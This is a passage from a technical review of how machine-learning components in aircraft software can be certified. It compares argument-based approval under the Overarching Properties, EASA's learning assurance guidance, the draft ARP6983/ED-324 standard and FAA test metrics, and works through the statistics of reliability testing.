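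Paul and colleagues call this an "ad-hoc solution". The first premise is the weak point, because someone has to think of every harmful behaviour of a system whose workings nobody can interpret. That premise is much easier to support for a harmless function, because one can assume the worst possible output without listing every cause. Innocuity is therefore hardest to show where the network's output can do serious harm, and it may be the easiest property to show at Level D.

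### A battery monitor at Level D

The 2023 study applied the properties to a backup power supply for a flight data recorder. The supply keeps the recorder running for ten minutes after the aircraft loses power. One network estimates how much charge remains in the supply's battery, and the system recharges the battery when the estimate is 30% or less. A second network estimates the battery's long-term health, and the system requests maintenance when this falls below 70%. The aim is to avoid unnecessary charging and maintenance.

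The team found two minor failure conditions: the supply might fail to provide backup power, or might provide it when it wasn't needed. They planned to use DO-178C for the conventional software and to use the properties only for the network components. Each of these components contains a filter that stops unusual inputs from reaching the network.

For Level D, Paul and colleagues dropped two premises from their general argument: that the training data contain no malicious or incorrect examples, and that developers trained the network on the intended data. They reasoned that training data resemble low-level requirements, which DO-178C does not require anyone to check at Level D. Their argument therefore depends on the standard it is supposed to replace, and they identify this dependence as something to improve.

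They trained the networks on NASA laboratory data from four lithium-ion batteries, using three for the health network and only one for the charge network. The requirements allow battery readings of up to 40 volts, but the laboratory charged its batteries to 4.2 volts. Unless engineers measure or scale the voltage differently, the data cover only a small part of the permitted range. High accuracy on the NASA data would therefore not show that the networks are correct across that range.

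The list of requirements also contains a mistake of the kind that intent is meant to catch. The requirement for the "No Fault" signal has the system set a different signal, "RIPS Active", which is supposed to mean that the backup is supplying power. A system built to this requirement would report that it was supplying power when it was only ready to do so. Tests based on the requirement would pass. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the requirement with what the stakeholders wanted.

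The study produced the networks, requirements and arguments but did not complete the assurance case. Its diagrams mark several claims that still lacked evidence. The team also conceded that it may be impossible to guarantee that test data represent all operating conditions when quantities such as temperature vary continuously.

Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* reports that later work on the health network established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data were not representative enough. This fits the idea that innocuity is easier to show when failures are minor. But in the 2023 argument, innocuity depends partly on the component meeting its requirements, so an applicant cannot rely on those requirements to prevent harm while correctness is still in doubt.

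### A runway alignment system at Level A

In the third phase of its research, GE tested the arguments on a function whose failure would be much more dangerous. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit, where a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

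The team modelled this design, assessed its hazards, wrote sample requirements and revised the arguments. They did not build the complete system. They used a network that other researchers had trained on flight simulator images. The images show one runway from a single camera on the right wing, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network's squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night.

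The hazard assessment lists six failure conditions at three levels:

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering; incorrect steering |
| Perception units together | Loss of position data; dangerously misleading position data |
| Network component | Wrong output caused by noise or distortion in the image; no output because the filter rejects unfamiliar data |

The team rated the first four as catastrophic. They also changed the argument for innocuity to let another component mitigate errors, because a perception unit cannot detect when its own network produces a wrong output for an ordinary image. In this design, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

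This protection is weaker than it appears because the requirement does not cover two units that agree on the same wrong answer. The study does not require three different networks, and three copies of one network could easily make the same mistake, especially at night. The runway sign project at least used two different networks.

The sample requirements would not support a claim of intent either. They require each unit to calculate the angle but not the distance from the centre line, and they specify no accuracy. Paul and colleagues present the requirement on training data as notional, so these gaps are understandable in research, but a real applicant would have to close them.

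The largest gap concerns innocuity, which requires a complete list of harmful failure conditions. Paul and colleagues state that their list is not exhaustive and that completeness is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world. They leave other basic questions open, such as how to define an unusual image, test whether data are representative, estimate a network's probability of failure, and detect its errors in operation. The study shows how someone might organise a Level A argument, but the evidence for one does not yet exist.

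### Doubts found in the lighting study

Luettig and colleagues applied the properties to the emergency-lighting version of their detector, which they had assigned to Level A. In their argument, they call for tests on the aircraft's hardware with real data, not simulations. To find unintended behaviour, they also call for noise tests, an analysis of which inputs influence the network, and an explanation of every outlier.

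They judge the approach favourably, mainly because it revealed what they could not show. They had studied everything they thought could affect an LED's electrical curve, but could not confirm that they had found every factor. They had no accepted way to measure whether they had enough test data. They also could not be sure that they had thought of every device someone might plug in, or every source of unintended behaviour. These doubts were realistic, since their system misclassified an unfamiliar green LED as a blue one.

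They marked part of the argument as unnecessary for the Level D cabin lights, so the same structure can be reduced for a less critical use. They also tried EASA's guidance for machine learning and found it much like working with DO-178C.

This evidence is useful but does not come from neutral observers. Zamira Daw, one of the Stuttgart authors, co-wrote the defence of the properties with Holloway. Daw and Holloway list more than a dozen case studies and conclude that projects are using the properties successfully. They do not report that any of these studies led to an authority's approval, and several of the machine learning studies mainly found gaps.

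### Objections to approval by argument

An argument can be persuasive without being sound. The GE argument for innocuity resembles a mathematical proof by contradiction, which may make it look stronger than it is. Its logic is reasonable, but the argument proves nothing until someone shows that the list of failures is complete. A busy reviewer might check that every box in the diagram has a document attached without checking whether the list is complete. Holloway concedes that the usual ways of judging arguments are not foolproof and require training and experience.

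Supporters can reply that DO-178C also contains an argument but leaves most of it unstated. Writing the reasons down at least gives reviewers something to criticise. This clarity is an advantage, but it does not make a new argument as trustworthy as the standard, because the new argument lacks the standard's service record.

Another worry is that two competent reviewers may reach different conclusions. Patmos' *Overarching Properties*, a page by an engineering consultancy, reports that the first public presentation in 2016 raised concerns about consistency, training, oversight, cost savings and acceptance by other authorities. Common criteria for judging arguments might make reviews more consistent, and the working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write them. Case studies revealed deficiencies in its attempts, and it turned to explicit arguments instead.

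Wasson and Holloway (2022) later provided guidance for applicants and reviewers in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*. Guidance and training should reduce disagreement, but Daw and Holloway reject the idea that a checklist could settle it. In their view, the properties are for technologies for which experts have not yet agreed on objectives. The applicant and the authority therefore have to negotiate both what to show and how to show it. Some inconsistency between projects is probably unavoidable until authorities have accepted enough arguments for other applicants to copy.

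This also makes the effort hard to predict. A company using DO-178C at Level D knows at the start that it has 26 objectives to meet. If it submits an argument instead, a reviewer may raise a new doubt late in the project that requires more data or a different design. The FAA says that the effort of approving an alternative depends on the software level, how much the alternative changes the development process, and how easily the agency can determine compliance. A low software level reduces the effort due to the first factor, but not necessarily the effort due to the other two.

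Applicants can limit the uncertainty by using the properties only for the network and DO-178C for everything else, as both GE studies propose. Applicants can also adapt one general argument to each product. Neither GE study reports how many hours its argument took, so any claim that this approach saves money remains untested.

### Is it worth the cost at Level D?

The 2023 study suggests that using the properties can add work at Level D. Paul and colleagues found that arguing for innocuity involved more emphasis on how a component could fail than conventional Level D development does, which led to more requirements. They still consider the approach a promising alternative to approving a network under DO-178C.

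The extra work has some value. The GE argument has an explicit premise that the test data represent the conditions in service, and no Level D objective in DO-178C covers this premise. But an applicant can add a check of the test data to a conventional DO-178C project without replacing the standard.

If a function's worst output is harmless and the developer can meet DO-178C as written, a complete argument based on the three properties is therefore hard to justify. If only one or two objectives cause trouble, as with the weights file, a short argument about those objectives should be enough.

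A full argument makes more sense for a small drone whose software is Level D even though a failure could cause a crash, because the applicant cannot assume that failure is harmless. It may also suit a company that plans to use similar networks at higher levels and wants to practise where mistakes have milder consequences. Daw and Holloway cite a comparison of arguments for one auxiliary power unit at Levels A and D as evidence that the method scales. The title of that comparison, *Leveling Arguments: Easier Said Than Done*, suggests that adapting a Level D argument to a higher level may take more than small changes.

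## Following a process designed for machine learning

An applicant who relies on the Overarching Properties has to negotiate what to show for each product. EASA prefers a common process, as in DO-178C, but with steps designed for software that gets its behaviour from data. EASA described this process in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The first version, published in December 2021, covered fewer uses, and Issue 02 followed in March 2024. The paper is not binding, and EASA does not regard it as definitive. But the agency can apply the paper's objectives to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the project will deal with an unsettled question.

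The central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to data and training. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that the trained model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, handles inputs that were not in its training data, and tolerates disturbances. EASA keeps the usual requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and changes it only for the layers that training produces.

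### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs from system requirements down to code, and the right side runs up through testing to the complete system. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. In the first half of the W, the developer works from the requirements to the data and training, then verifies the trained model. In the second half, the developer puts the model on the aircraft's computer and tests it there and in the complete system.

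The hypothetical network that suggests cruising altitudes can illustrate each stage. The target is for at least 99% of its suggested altitudes to require at most 1% more fuel than the best altitude.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

The developer starts with the network's requirements and the conditions in which it must meet them. EASA distinguishes between the operational domain, which covers the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain, which covers those for the machine-learning part. An airline might describe the operational domain as "flights within Europe all year, including ferry flights without passengers". In the operational design domain, this becomes ranges of numbers, such as aircraft weights from 42 to 79 tonnes.

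The evidence could be a table, reviewed by pilots and engineers, that shows how each range was derived from a system-level condition. A developer who forgot the ferry flights might start the range at 50 tonnes, and lighter aircraft would then be missing from both the training data and the tests. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives developers little guidance on translating system-level conditions into ranges, even though much of their later argument depends on it.

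The operational design domain can also partly substitute for traceability. Nobody can trace a suggested altitude to a rule in the network, but an engineer can check whether the inputs were within the stated conditions. This check is weaker than traceability because it shows only whether the network was meant to work in that case, not why it gave a particular answer.

### Data management

EASA's objectives for data include defining quality requirements and checking the data against them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list completeness, accuracy and correct labels among the qualities to cover.

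To check that the data is complete, the developer could divide weight, temperature and wind into ten bands each, which gives 1,000 combinations, and require at least 50 examples of each combination that can occur. The evidence would be the number of examples in every combination. A collection of 100,000 examples has an average of 100 per combination, but the developer could see from the counts whether any are nearly empty. A fourth input with ten bands would give 10,000 combinations and reduce the average to ten. The method is therefore impractical for images, which have thousands of inputs.

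To check the labels, an engineer could use a separate program to recalculate the best altitude for 300 randomly chosen examples. If all 300 labels are right, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong, because a collection with 1% wrong labels would pass this check only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The developer also keeps the training, tuning and testing data separate, and records which data went into each version of the model. If the model later gives a strange suggestion, engineers can look for the cause in the data used for that version.

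### Training

One objective for this stage is to identify the training environment, meaning the computers, software libraries and other tools that produced the model. The evidence could be a record of their versions, the settings, the random starting weights and the data version.

The developer has to qualify these tools (formally show that they are dependable) only when claiming credit for them, for example by arguing that the model is safe because the training software reliably produces safe models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the frozen model. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. Such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies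 its output.

### Verifying the trained model

The developer next tests the frozen model on independent data that reflect conditions in service. One of EASA's more demanding objectives is to provide a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on those already tried.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple bound. If a developer tests a fixed model on *n* independent cases, there is at least 95% confidence that its true failure rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

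√(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*)

With 100,000 test cases, this margin is 0.39 percentage points. If the altitude network misses its fuel target in 0.5% of the tests, its true failure rate should be no more than 0.89%, within the permitted 1%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 points, so this formula could not show that the network meets the requirement even if it passed every test. Other formulas give tighter limits when failures are rare.

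The calculation assumes that the test cases have the same mix of conditions as future flights. If the tests omit ferry flights, the bound does not apply to them. Developers may add theoretical analyses, such as measures of the network's complexity. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded a project called Machine Learning Application Approval to research practical methods. In Issue 02, EASA acknowledged that methods for some of its most challenging objectives were not yet available at the highest assurance levels.

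### From the model to the aircraft

When developers prepare the model for the aircraft's computer, they have to document every change and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If they round the weights to save memory, for example, they could compare the original and rounded versions on the same 100,000 cases. If the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, adding the margin gives an upper bound of 1.09%, which is too high to show that the model still meets its requirement.

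The next stage is to verify that the implemented model keeps the performance measured earlier when it runs on the aircraft's computer. The evidence would include accuracy, response time, memory use, and the exact hardware and software versions. If the developer later changes the platform, an impact analysis has to determine which objectives to reassess.

Finally, engineers integrate the network with the rest of the system and test the whole system against its requirements. They might enter a weight outside the operational design domain and check that the display shows no suggestion. They could also make the network suggest an altitude that is too high and check that the conventional altitude limit hides it.

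EASA also expects the system to explain its output to users in a form that suits their task. For example, a pilot might want to see the expected fuel saving and the wind forecast behind a suggestion. EASA expects the system to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation as well.

### What becomes lighter for a low-criticality function

EASA groups its guidance into four blocks, and applicants must always complete the first, the trustworthiness analysis, in full. In it, they describe the application and assess its safety, security and ethics. Even the developer of a network that controls cabin lights would therefore need an ethics-based assessment, which is not part of DO-178C at any level.

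The depth of the other three blocks can vary with the application:

- AI assurance covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers and investigators, and data recording.
- Human factors covers explanations for users and how people work with the system.
- Safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains when the developer cannot fully understand the model.

EASA adjusts the objectives in these blocks according to the assurance level and the system's degree of authority. It uses an additional scale for information security objectives. In 2026, the agency described the principle as matching effort to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

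A lighter version of this process may still require more than DO-178C does at Level D. The trained network replaces low-level requirements, which DO-178C does not require anyone to check at Level D, and EASA's additions concern the network and the data used to develop it. Any data or training objective that remains at Level D therefore adds to the 26 objectives DO-178C already sets.

EASA initially accepts supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the right answer, up to Level C. It accepts unsupervised learning, which works without labels, only at Level D, because methods for meeting objectives such as the generalisation bound are less mature.

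This restriction could affect safeguards as well as main functions. The autoencoder in the Stuttgart lighting study learns what normal measurements look like without labels, so it would usually count as unsupervised. If a developer used the same kind of safeguard in a Level C function, EASA might accept the classifier but not the autoencoder that protects it.

EASA also does not allow a reduced assurance level for the items inside a machine-learning component. Engineers can sometimes give two independent items a lower level than the function they jointly perform, as in the Level C version of the runway sign system, which uses two Level D networks. EASA's restriction appears to rule out that design, but EASA plans to review the restriction as it gains experience.

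### AI levels are not assurance levels

EASA also assigns each application an AI level, which describes how people and the system share decisions and actions. Its 2024 concept paper has Levels 1 to 3, and its 2026 summary adds Level 0. The examples in the table are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

| AI level | Role of the system | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | Collects or analyses information without dealing directly with a user or influencing a decision | Sorting recorded engine data for storage |
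| 1A: human augmentation | Supports what the user perceives | Reading runway signs aloud |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | Helps the user choose, but the user decides and acts | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2A and 2B: cooperation and collaboration | Can choose and carry out actions while the user oversees it and can override it | Braking at a "do not enter" sign unless the pilot intervenes |
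| 3A: safeguarded automation | Has full authority to decide and act, with a person monitoring remotely | Taxiing an aircraft under remote supervision |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts without a user | Setting the colour of cabin lights automatically |

An assurance level depends on the harm a failure could cause, so a function can have a low AI Level and a high assurance level, or the reverse. A network that supplies an attitude display might be at AI Level 1A because the pilot makes every decision, but it would require Level A software on a large aeroplane because misleading attitude information is catastrophic. A network that sets the colour of cabin lights could be at AI Level 3B even though its failure would be harmless.

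The distinction determines which guidance an applicant can use. Issue 02 covers only AI Levels 1 and 2, so it excludes even a low-criticality function if that function acts entirely on its own. It does cover a Level D function that shares tasks with a pilot, though such a function may need considerable work on human factors. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and expects applicants to consider training, alerts, ways to override the system and recovery when something goes wrong.

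### The draft industry standard

EASA's paper sets objectives, but applicants also need agreed methods of meeting them. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard for this purpose, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The standard follows a similar W-shaped process, and developers would still use the existing standards ARP4754 for the system and DO-178C for the airborne code.

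The draft groups the learned parts into a machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE define the constituent as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, treated as one unit for assurance. It can be part of a single program, such as the altitude network with the code that scales its inputs, or contain several pieces of hardware and software, such as a vision system with its own graphics processor. EASA uses a similar concept but describes it as a collection of hardware or software items.

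Treating the parts as one unit helps catch errors in how they work together. If the scaling code supplies weights in pounds to a network trained on kilograms, the code and the network may each pass their own tests but give wrong altitudes when combined.

Within the process, developers define the constituent's requirements and architecture, manage the data, and design and train the model. Validation checks whether the requirements are right, and verification checks whether the data and model meet them. Developers then have to preserve the model's performance as they move it into airborne hardware or software.

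The first edition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It is limited to supervised learning that stops before release, and to functions that a functional hazard assessment has placed at Level C or D. The objectives a developer must meet and the documents it must produce depend on how a failure would affect safety.

It does not cover human factors or information security, so it could not be the only means of meeting EASA's guidance. The committee is preparing separate reports on both subjects.

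### A standard that keeps slipping

The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from 1 August until mid-September. At that point, the committee planned another SAE ballot in March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

The committee has since moved its target. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and the working group's next meeting for 7 December. A report with examples of how to use the standard has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, when EUROCAE also lists a report with supporting information. Even if the committee meets its December target, early users will have to apply the standard for some months without either report.

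In its 2025 consultation, EUROCAE called the draft a "Process Standard" for products that implement AI, but the current title refers to "Development and Assurance considerations" for machine learning.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard may arrive too late to support EASA's rulemaking. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic systems and the full development of models, and to reflect experience from many applications. Until the committee publishes the standard, applicants can study the draft but cannot cite it as a finished standard.

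### Where EASA's rules stand

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link it to the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. EASA has to fit the Act's requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk into aviation's existing rules.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and eventually support AI in other areas of aviation.

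A second proposal is meant to apply this general framework to the regulations for individual areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

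EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. This draft extends the paper to advanced automation, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge).

The proposal may also relax the rule on assurance levels. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, a system that makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one. An EASA board would decide each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system could go below a set minimum. Depending on that minimum, some Level C functions might become eligible for Level D.

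Issue 02 already covers the main technical questions for a low-criticality function that uses supervised learning and assists a pilot. However, neither the rules nor the industry standard is final, so the applicant has to agree with EASA on using Issue 02 for the project, as companies have done with early applications.

### Judging the process or the deployed model

The FAA takes part in the joint committee but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, objects that the draft emphasises how developers produce a model over how well the deployed model works. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six measurable characteristics, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

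A team can document a good process and still produce a poor model. Two teams could follow the same steps with the same data but start from different random weights, and their networks could fail on different inputs. Their records would be almost identical, so only examining the finished networks would reveal the difference. The new process also has no service record, and direct measurement is a realistic alternative at Level D.

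The committee replies that its draft also sets requirements for performance and data quality, and that the process protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. Its presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are compatible only if a network that gives some wrong answers can still count as correct, which makes the choice of threshold very important.

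One argument for controlling the process is that tests can miss rare faults. Suppose the altitude network fails whenever part of the wind forecast is missing, which happens in one case in 100,000. A set of 100,000 random tests has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A developer who lists missing forecasts in the operational design domain can create and test 1,000 examples. This helps only with conditions that someone thinks of, so a process cannot guarantee that the developer finds every rare fault.

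The argument is stronger for errors in the data. Suppose the program that calculated the labels treated headwinds as tailwinds in some forecasts. If the training and test data contain the same mistake, the network will learn it and may still pass 99.5% of its tests. More tests from the same collection would not expose the problem. Recalculating a sample of labels by another method probably would, and the developer could correct the data before spending time on training and testing.

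The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. The FAA's six characteristics include whether the data cover the valid range of inputs, so the agency looks at more than test scores. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the frozen model instead of the training environment. Both agencies would reject a network that performed poorly, even if its records were excellent.

A strict process standard and an assessment of the deployed model are more likely to give different results for a network that performs well but has an incomplete development record. Developers often start with a network that another organisation has already trained, and may have no access to the original training data. Under a strict process standard, good test results do not make up for this. An authority that concentrates on the deployed model could accept the network if the applicant had enough independent test data. Proposed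 Issue 03 reportedly allows some ready-made models, with strict limits on criticality and careful performance evaluation, which would bring EASA closer to this position.

For a function whose worst output is harmless, the data checks are the most valuable part of the new process, because tests that use the same faulty data cannot replace them. Detailed training records add less, since the developer can test the resulting model directly. Level D software on a small drone may still cause a crash, so there is more reason to follow the whole process and to limit the harm an undiscovered fault could do.

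## Showing by test that the trained component is good enough

Whether testing can show that a finished network is reliable enough depends on how rarely it is allowed to fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), divide systems into three bands. Low reliability means more than one failure per thousand hours, moderate reliability means between that rate and one per ten million hours, and ultrareliability means fewer still. They conclude that experiments can measure the reliability of software in the first two bands but not in the third. The reference figure for minor failure conditions on large aeroplanes, one in a thousand per hour, is the boundary between the low and moderate bands. A developer can therefore measure the reliability of a Level D function by testing, but has to infer that of a Level A function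 from how the software was built.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a network fails on a proportion *p* of the cases it meets in service. A developer tests it on *n* cases, chosen independently and with the same mix of conditions as in service. Each case passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the developer sees no failures, *p* could still be above zero. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

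(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. After 300 cases without a failure the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A network with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than once in 20 attempts.

For a function that runs continuously, the developer counts test hours instead of test cases. If failures arrive at random at a constant average rate, the number of failure-free hours needed is about three divided by the target failure rate per hour.

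| Target rate per hour | Failure condition with this figure on a large aeroplane | Failure-free hours needed | On one test computer | On 100 test computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

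These figures assume that no failures occur during testing. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,700 hours instead of 3,000 to support the first target. If the developer changes the software after a failure, the count should in principle start again, because the earlier hours were spent testing a different program.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result in a different way. It finds that someone whose only evidence is a test without failures should give the software a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing, so 3,000 hours without a failure would support a 50% chance of another 3,000.

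Littlewood and Strigini also consider how much a good development process adds. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing. They think this is probably optimistic, because new projects differ from old ones. A process record added to a few thousand hours of testing therefore cannot support a target of one in a billion, though that much testing is enough on its own for a target of one in a thousand.

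### Hours, cases and failure rates

The targets in the table apply to failure conditions of aircraft systems. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, so 3,000 hours without a failure do not by themselves meet any DO-178C objective. A developer would have to offer the result as alternative evidence.

A failure rate makes sense for software because a program's surroundings supply its inputs in an unpredictable order, so failures arrive at random. Butler and Finelli make this point while accepting that the program itself is either right or wrong for a given input, which is why some engineers object to failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini make the stronger claim that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers treat the other risks numerically.

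The amount of testing also depends on how often the function produces an answer. A camera network that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every error counted as a failure, the network could get at most one image in 36 million wrong and still meet a target of one failure per thousand hours. Showing this would take 108 million independent images without an error. A network that suggests a cruising altitude once an hour would need only 3,000 error-free cases for the same target, and a desktop computer could run them in minutes.

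Butler and Finelli calculated this effect for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. The average wait for one failure is 1.14 million years if the system handles ten inputs a second, but 1.32 years if it handles one a day. They set slow systems aside because flight controls handle frequent inputs. Since many advisory functions are slow, this exception matters more for low-criticality software than for the software they studied.

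They add that checking an answer may take longer than producing it. For the altitude network, the slow conventional calculation can supply the right answers overnight, but someone usually has to label each image.

The developer of a camera function can reduce the testing burden by defining a failure as, for example, output that stays wrong for a full second. One misread image seldom matters if the next, a tenth of a second later, is read correctly. But this definition helps only if errors are brief, and they may not be, because the function tends to misread successive images for the same reason.

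### A classifier that makes some mistakes

Most trained networks make errors, so a developer usually needs an interval instead of the zero-failure limit. Suppose a network classifies images of a taxiway as dry, wet or snow-covered, and is required to be wrong on at most 1% of images. In a test on 2,000 independent images, it makes 14 mistakes, or 0.7%.

The standard exact method gives a 95% interval from 0.38% to 1.17%. A network with a true error rate of 0.38% would make 14 or more mistakes in only 2.5% of such tests, and one with a rate of 1.17% would make 14 or fewer equally rarely. The measured error rate meets the requirement, but the true rate could plausibly be above 1%. If the network made 35 mistakes on 5,000 images, the measured rate would still be 0.7%, but the upper end of the interval would fall to 0.97%.

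Now suppose the 2,000 images came from 20 flights, with 100 images from each. Images from one flight share the same light, camera, airport and weather, so a network that gets one of them wrong is likely to get others wrong too. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of images per flight and *r* measures how closely the errors within a flight go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if all the images in a flight are right or wrong together. With *r* at 0.2, the 2,000 images are worth only 96 independent ones:

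2,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 96

Even a perfect score on 96 independent images would show only that the error rate is below about 3%. If *r* were 1, the test would amount to 20 independent trials, and a perfect score would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 14%.

Taking more images on the same flights hardly helps. If the developer instead took five images on each of 400 flights, the 2,000 images would be worth about 1,100 independent ones, more than eleven times as much evidence. A developer can estimate *r* from the test results by checking whether the mistakes are concentrated on a few flights or spread across many. Test reports should therefore give the number of flights, airports and days as well as the number of images. The runway sign team's simulated images, for example, all came from four airports.

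### Six characteristics the FAA wants measured

Error rate is one of six characteristics the FAA wants applicants to measure. The table gives Bezzecchi and colleagues' definition of each and applies it to the invented altitude network. The numbers are illustrations, not FAA limits.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | 99.5% of suggestions are within 500 feet of the calculated best altitude | Compare the two for every example used in development |
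| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The display shows an altitude for every valid input and stays blank for every invalid one | Try values just inside and just outside each limit, and impossible values such as a negative weight |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model predicts new cases | At least 99% of suggestions use no more than 1% more fuel than the best altitude | Run flights that the developer kept out of training and tuning |
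| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The 99% figure holds with 95% confidence in each of ten weight bands | Calculate the limit separately for each band, from independent flights |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A change of 100 kg in weight moves the suggestion by no more than 200 feet, before rounding | Shift each input by a small amount across thousands of cases |
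| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid range of inputs | Every possible combination of weight, temperature and wind bands has at least 50 examples | Count the examples in each combination |

Precision here measures how well a network fits its development data, while expected error measures how it is likely to do on new data. A network can reproduce its development data almost perfectly and still do badly on new flights, and a large difference between the two scores suggests that it has memorised examples. The name "precision" is confusing because in object detection it means the share of reported objects that are really there.

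The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour covers only inputs outside the operational design domain. Errors inside the domain, between training examples, are at least as worrying as errors outside it, and Cofer's collision-avoidance work found a dangerous answer to an ordinary input. An applicant should therefore also limit how bad a wrong answer inside the domain can be. For the altitude network, the conventional program does this by hiding suggestions above the maximum altitude.

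Because of the confidence requirement, a developer has to plan the size of a test in advance. In a given weight band, 300 flights with no missed fuel targets would be enough to show an error rate below 1%. But a network that misses its target on 0.5% of flights, well within that limit, would complete 300 flights without a miss only 22% of the time. With 2,000 flights in each band, the developer could accept up to 12 misses, and the same network would pass about 79% of the time.

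None of the six has an official threshold, so for now the applicant has to propose the numbers and defend them. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report intended to inform the FAA, identifies similar evidence about a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs and the quality of its data. It does not specify how much of that evidence is enough for a given criticality. In its roadmap, the FAA anticipates an industry standard for validating some learned algorithms purely from their inputs and outputs, but gives no date.

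### What the tests leave out

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble future use. If an airline tests the taxiway classifier at airports in Spain, a low error rate there does not show that the classifier will make few errors in Norway. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the reliability that users experience with conventional software also varies greatly between sites, and engineers have no accepted way to predict it in one environment from tests in another.

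Mechanical engineers can often avoid this problem by testing a part under harsher conditions than it will meet. A bracket that survives twice the expected load should survive the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning fails for software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of one identifiable stress. They regard stress testing as a way to find faults, not to measure dependability.

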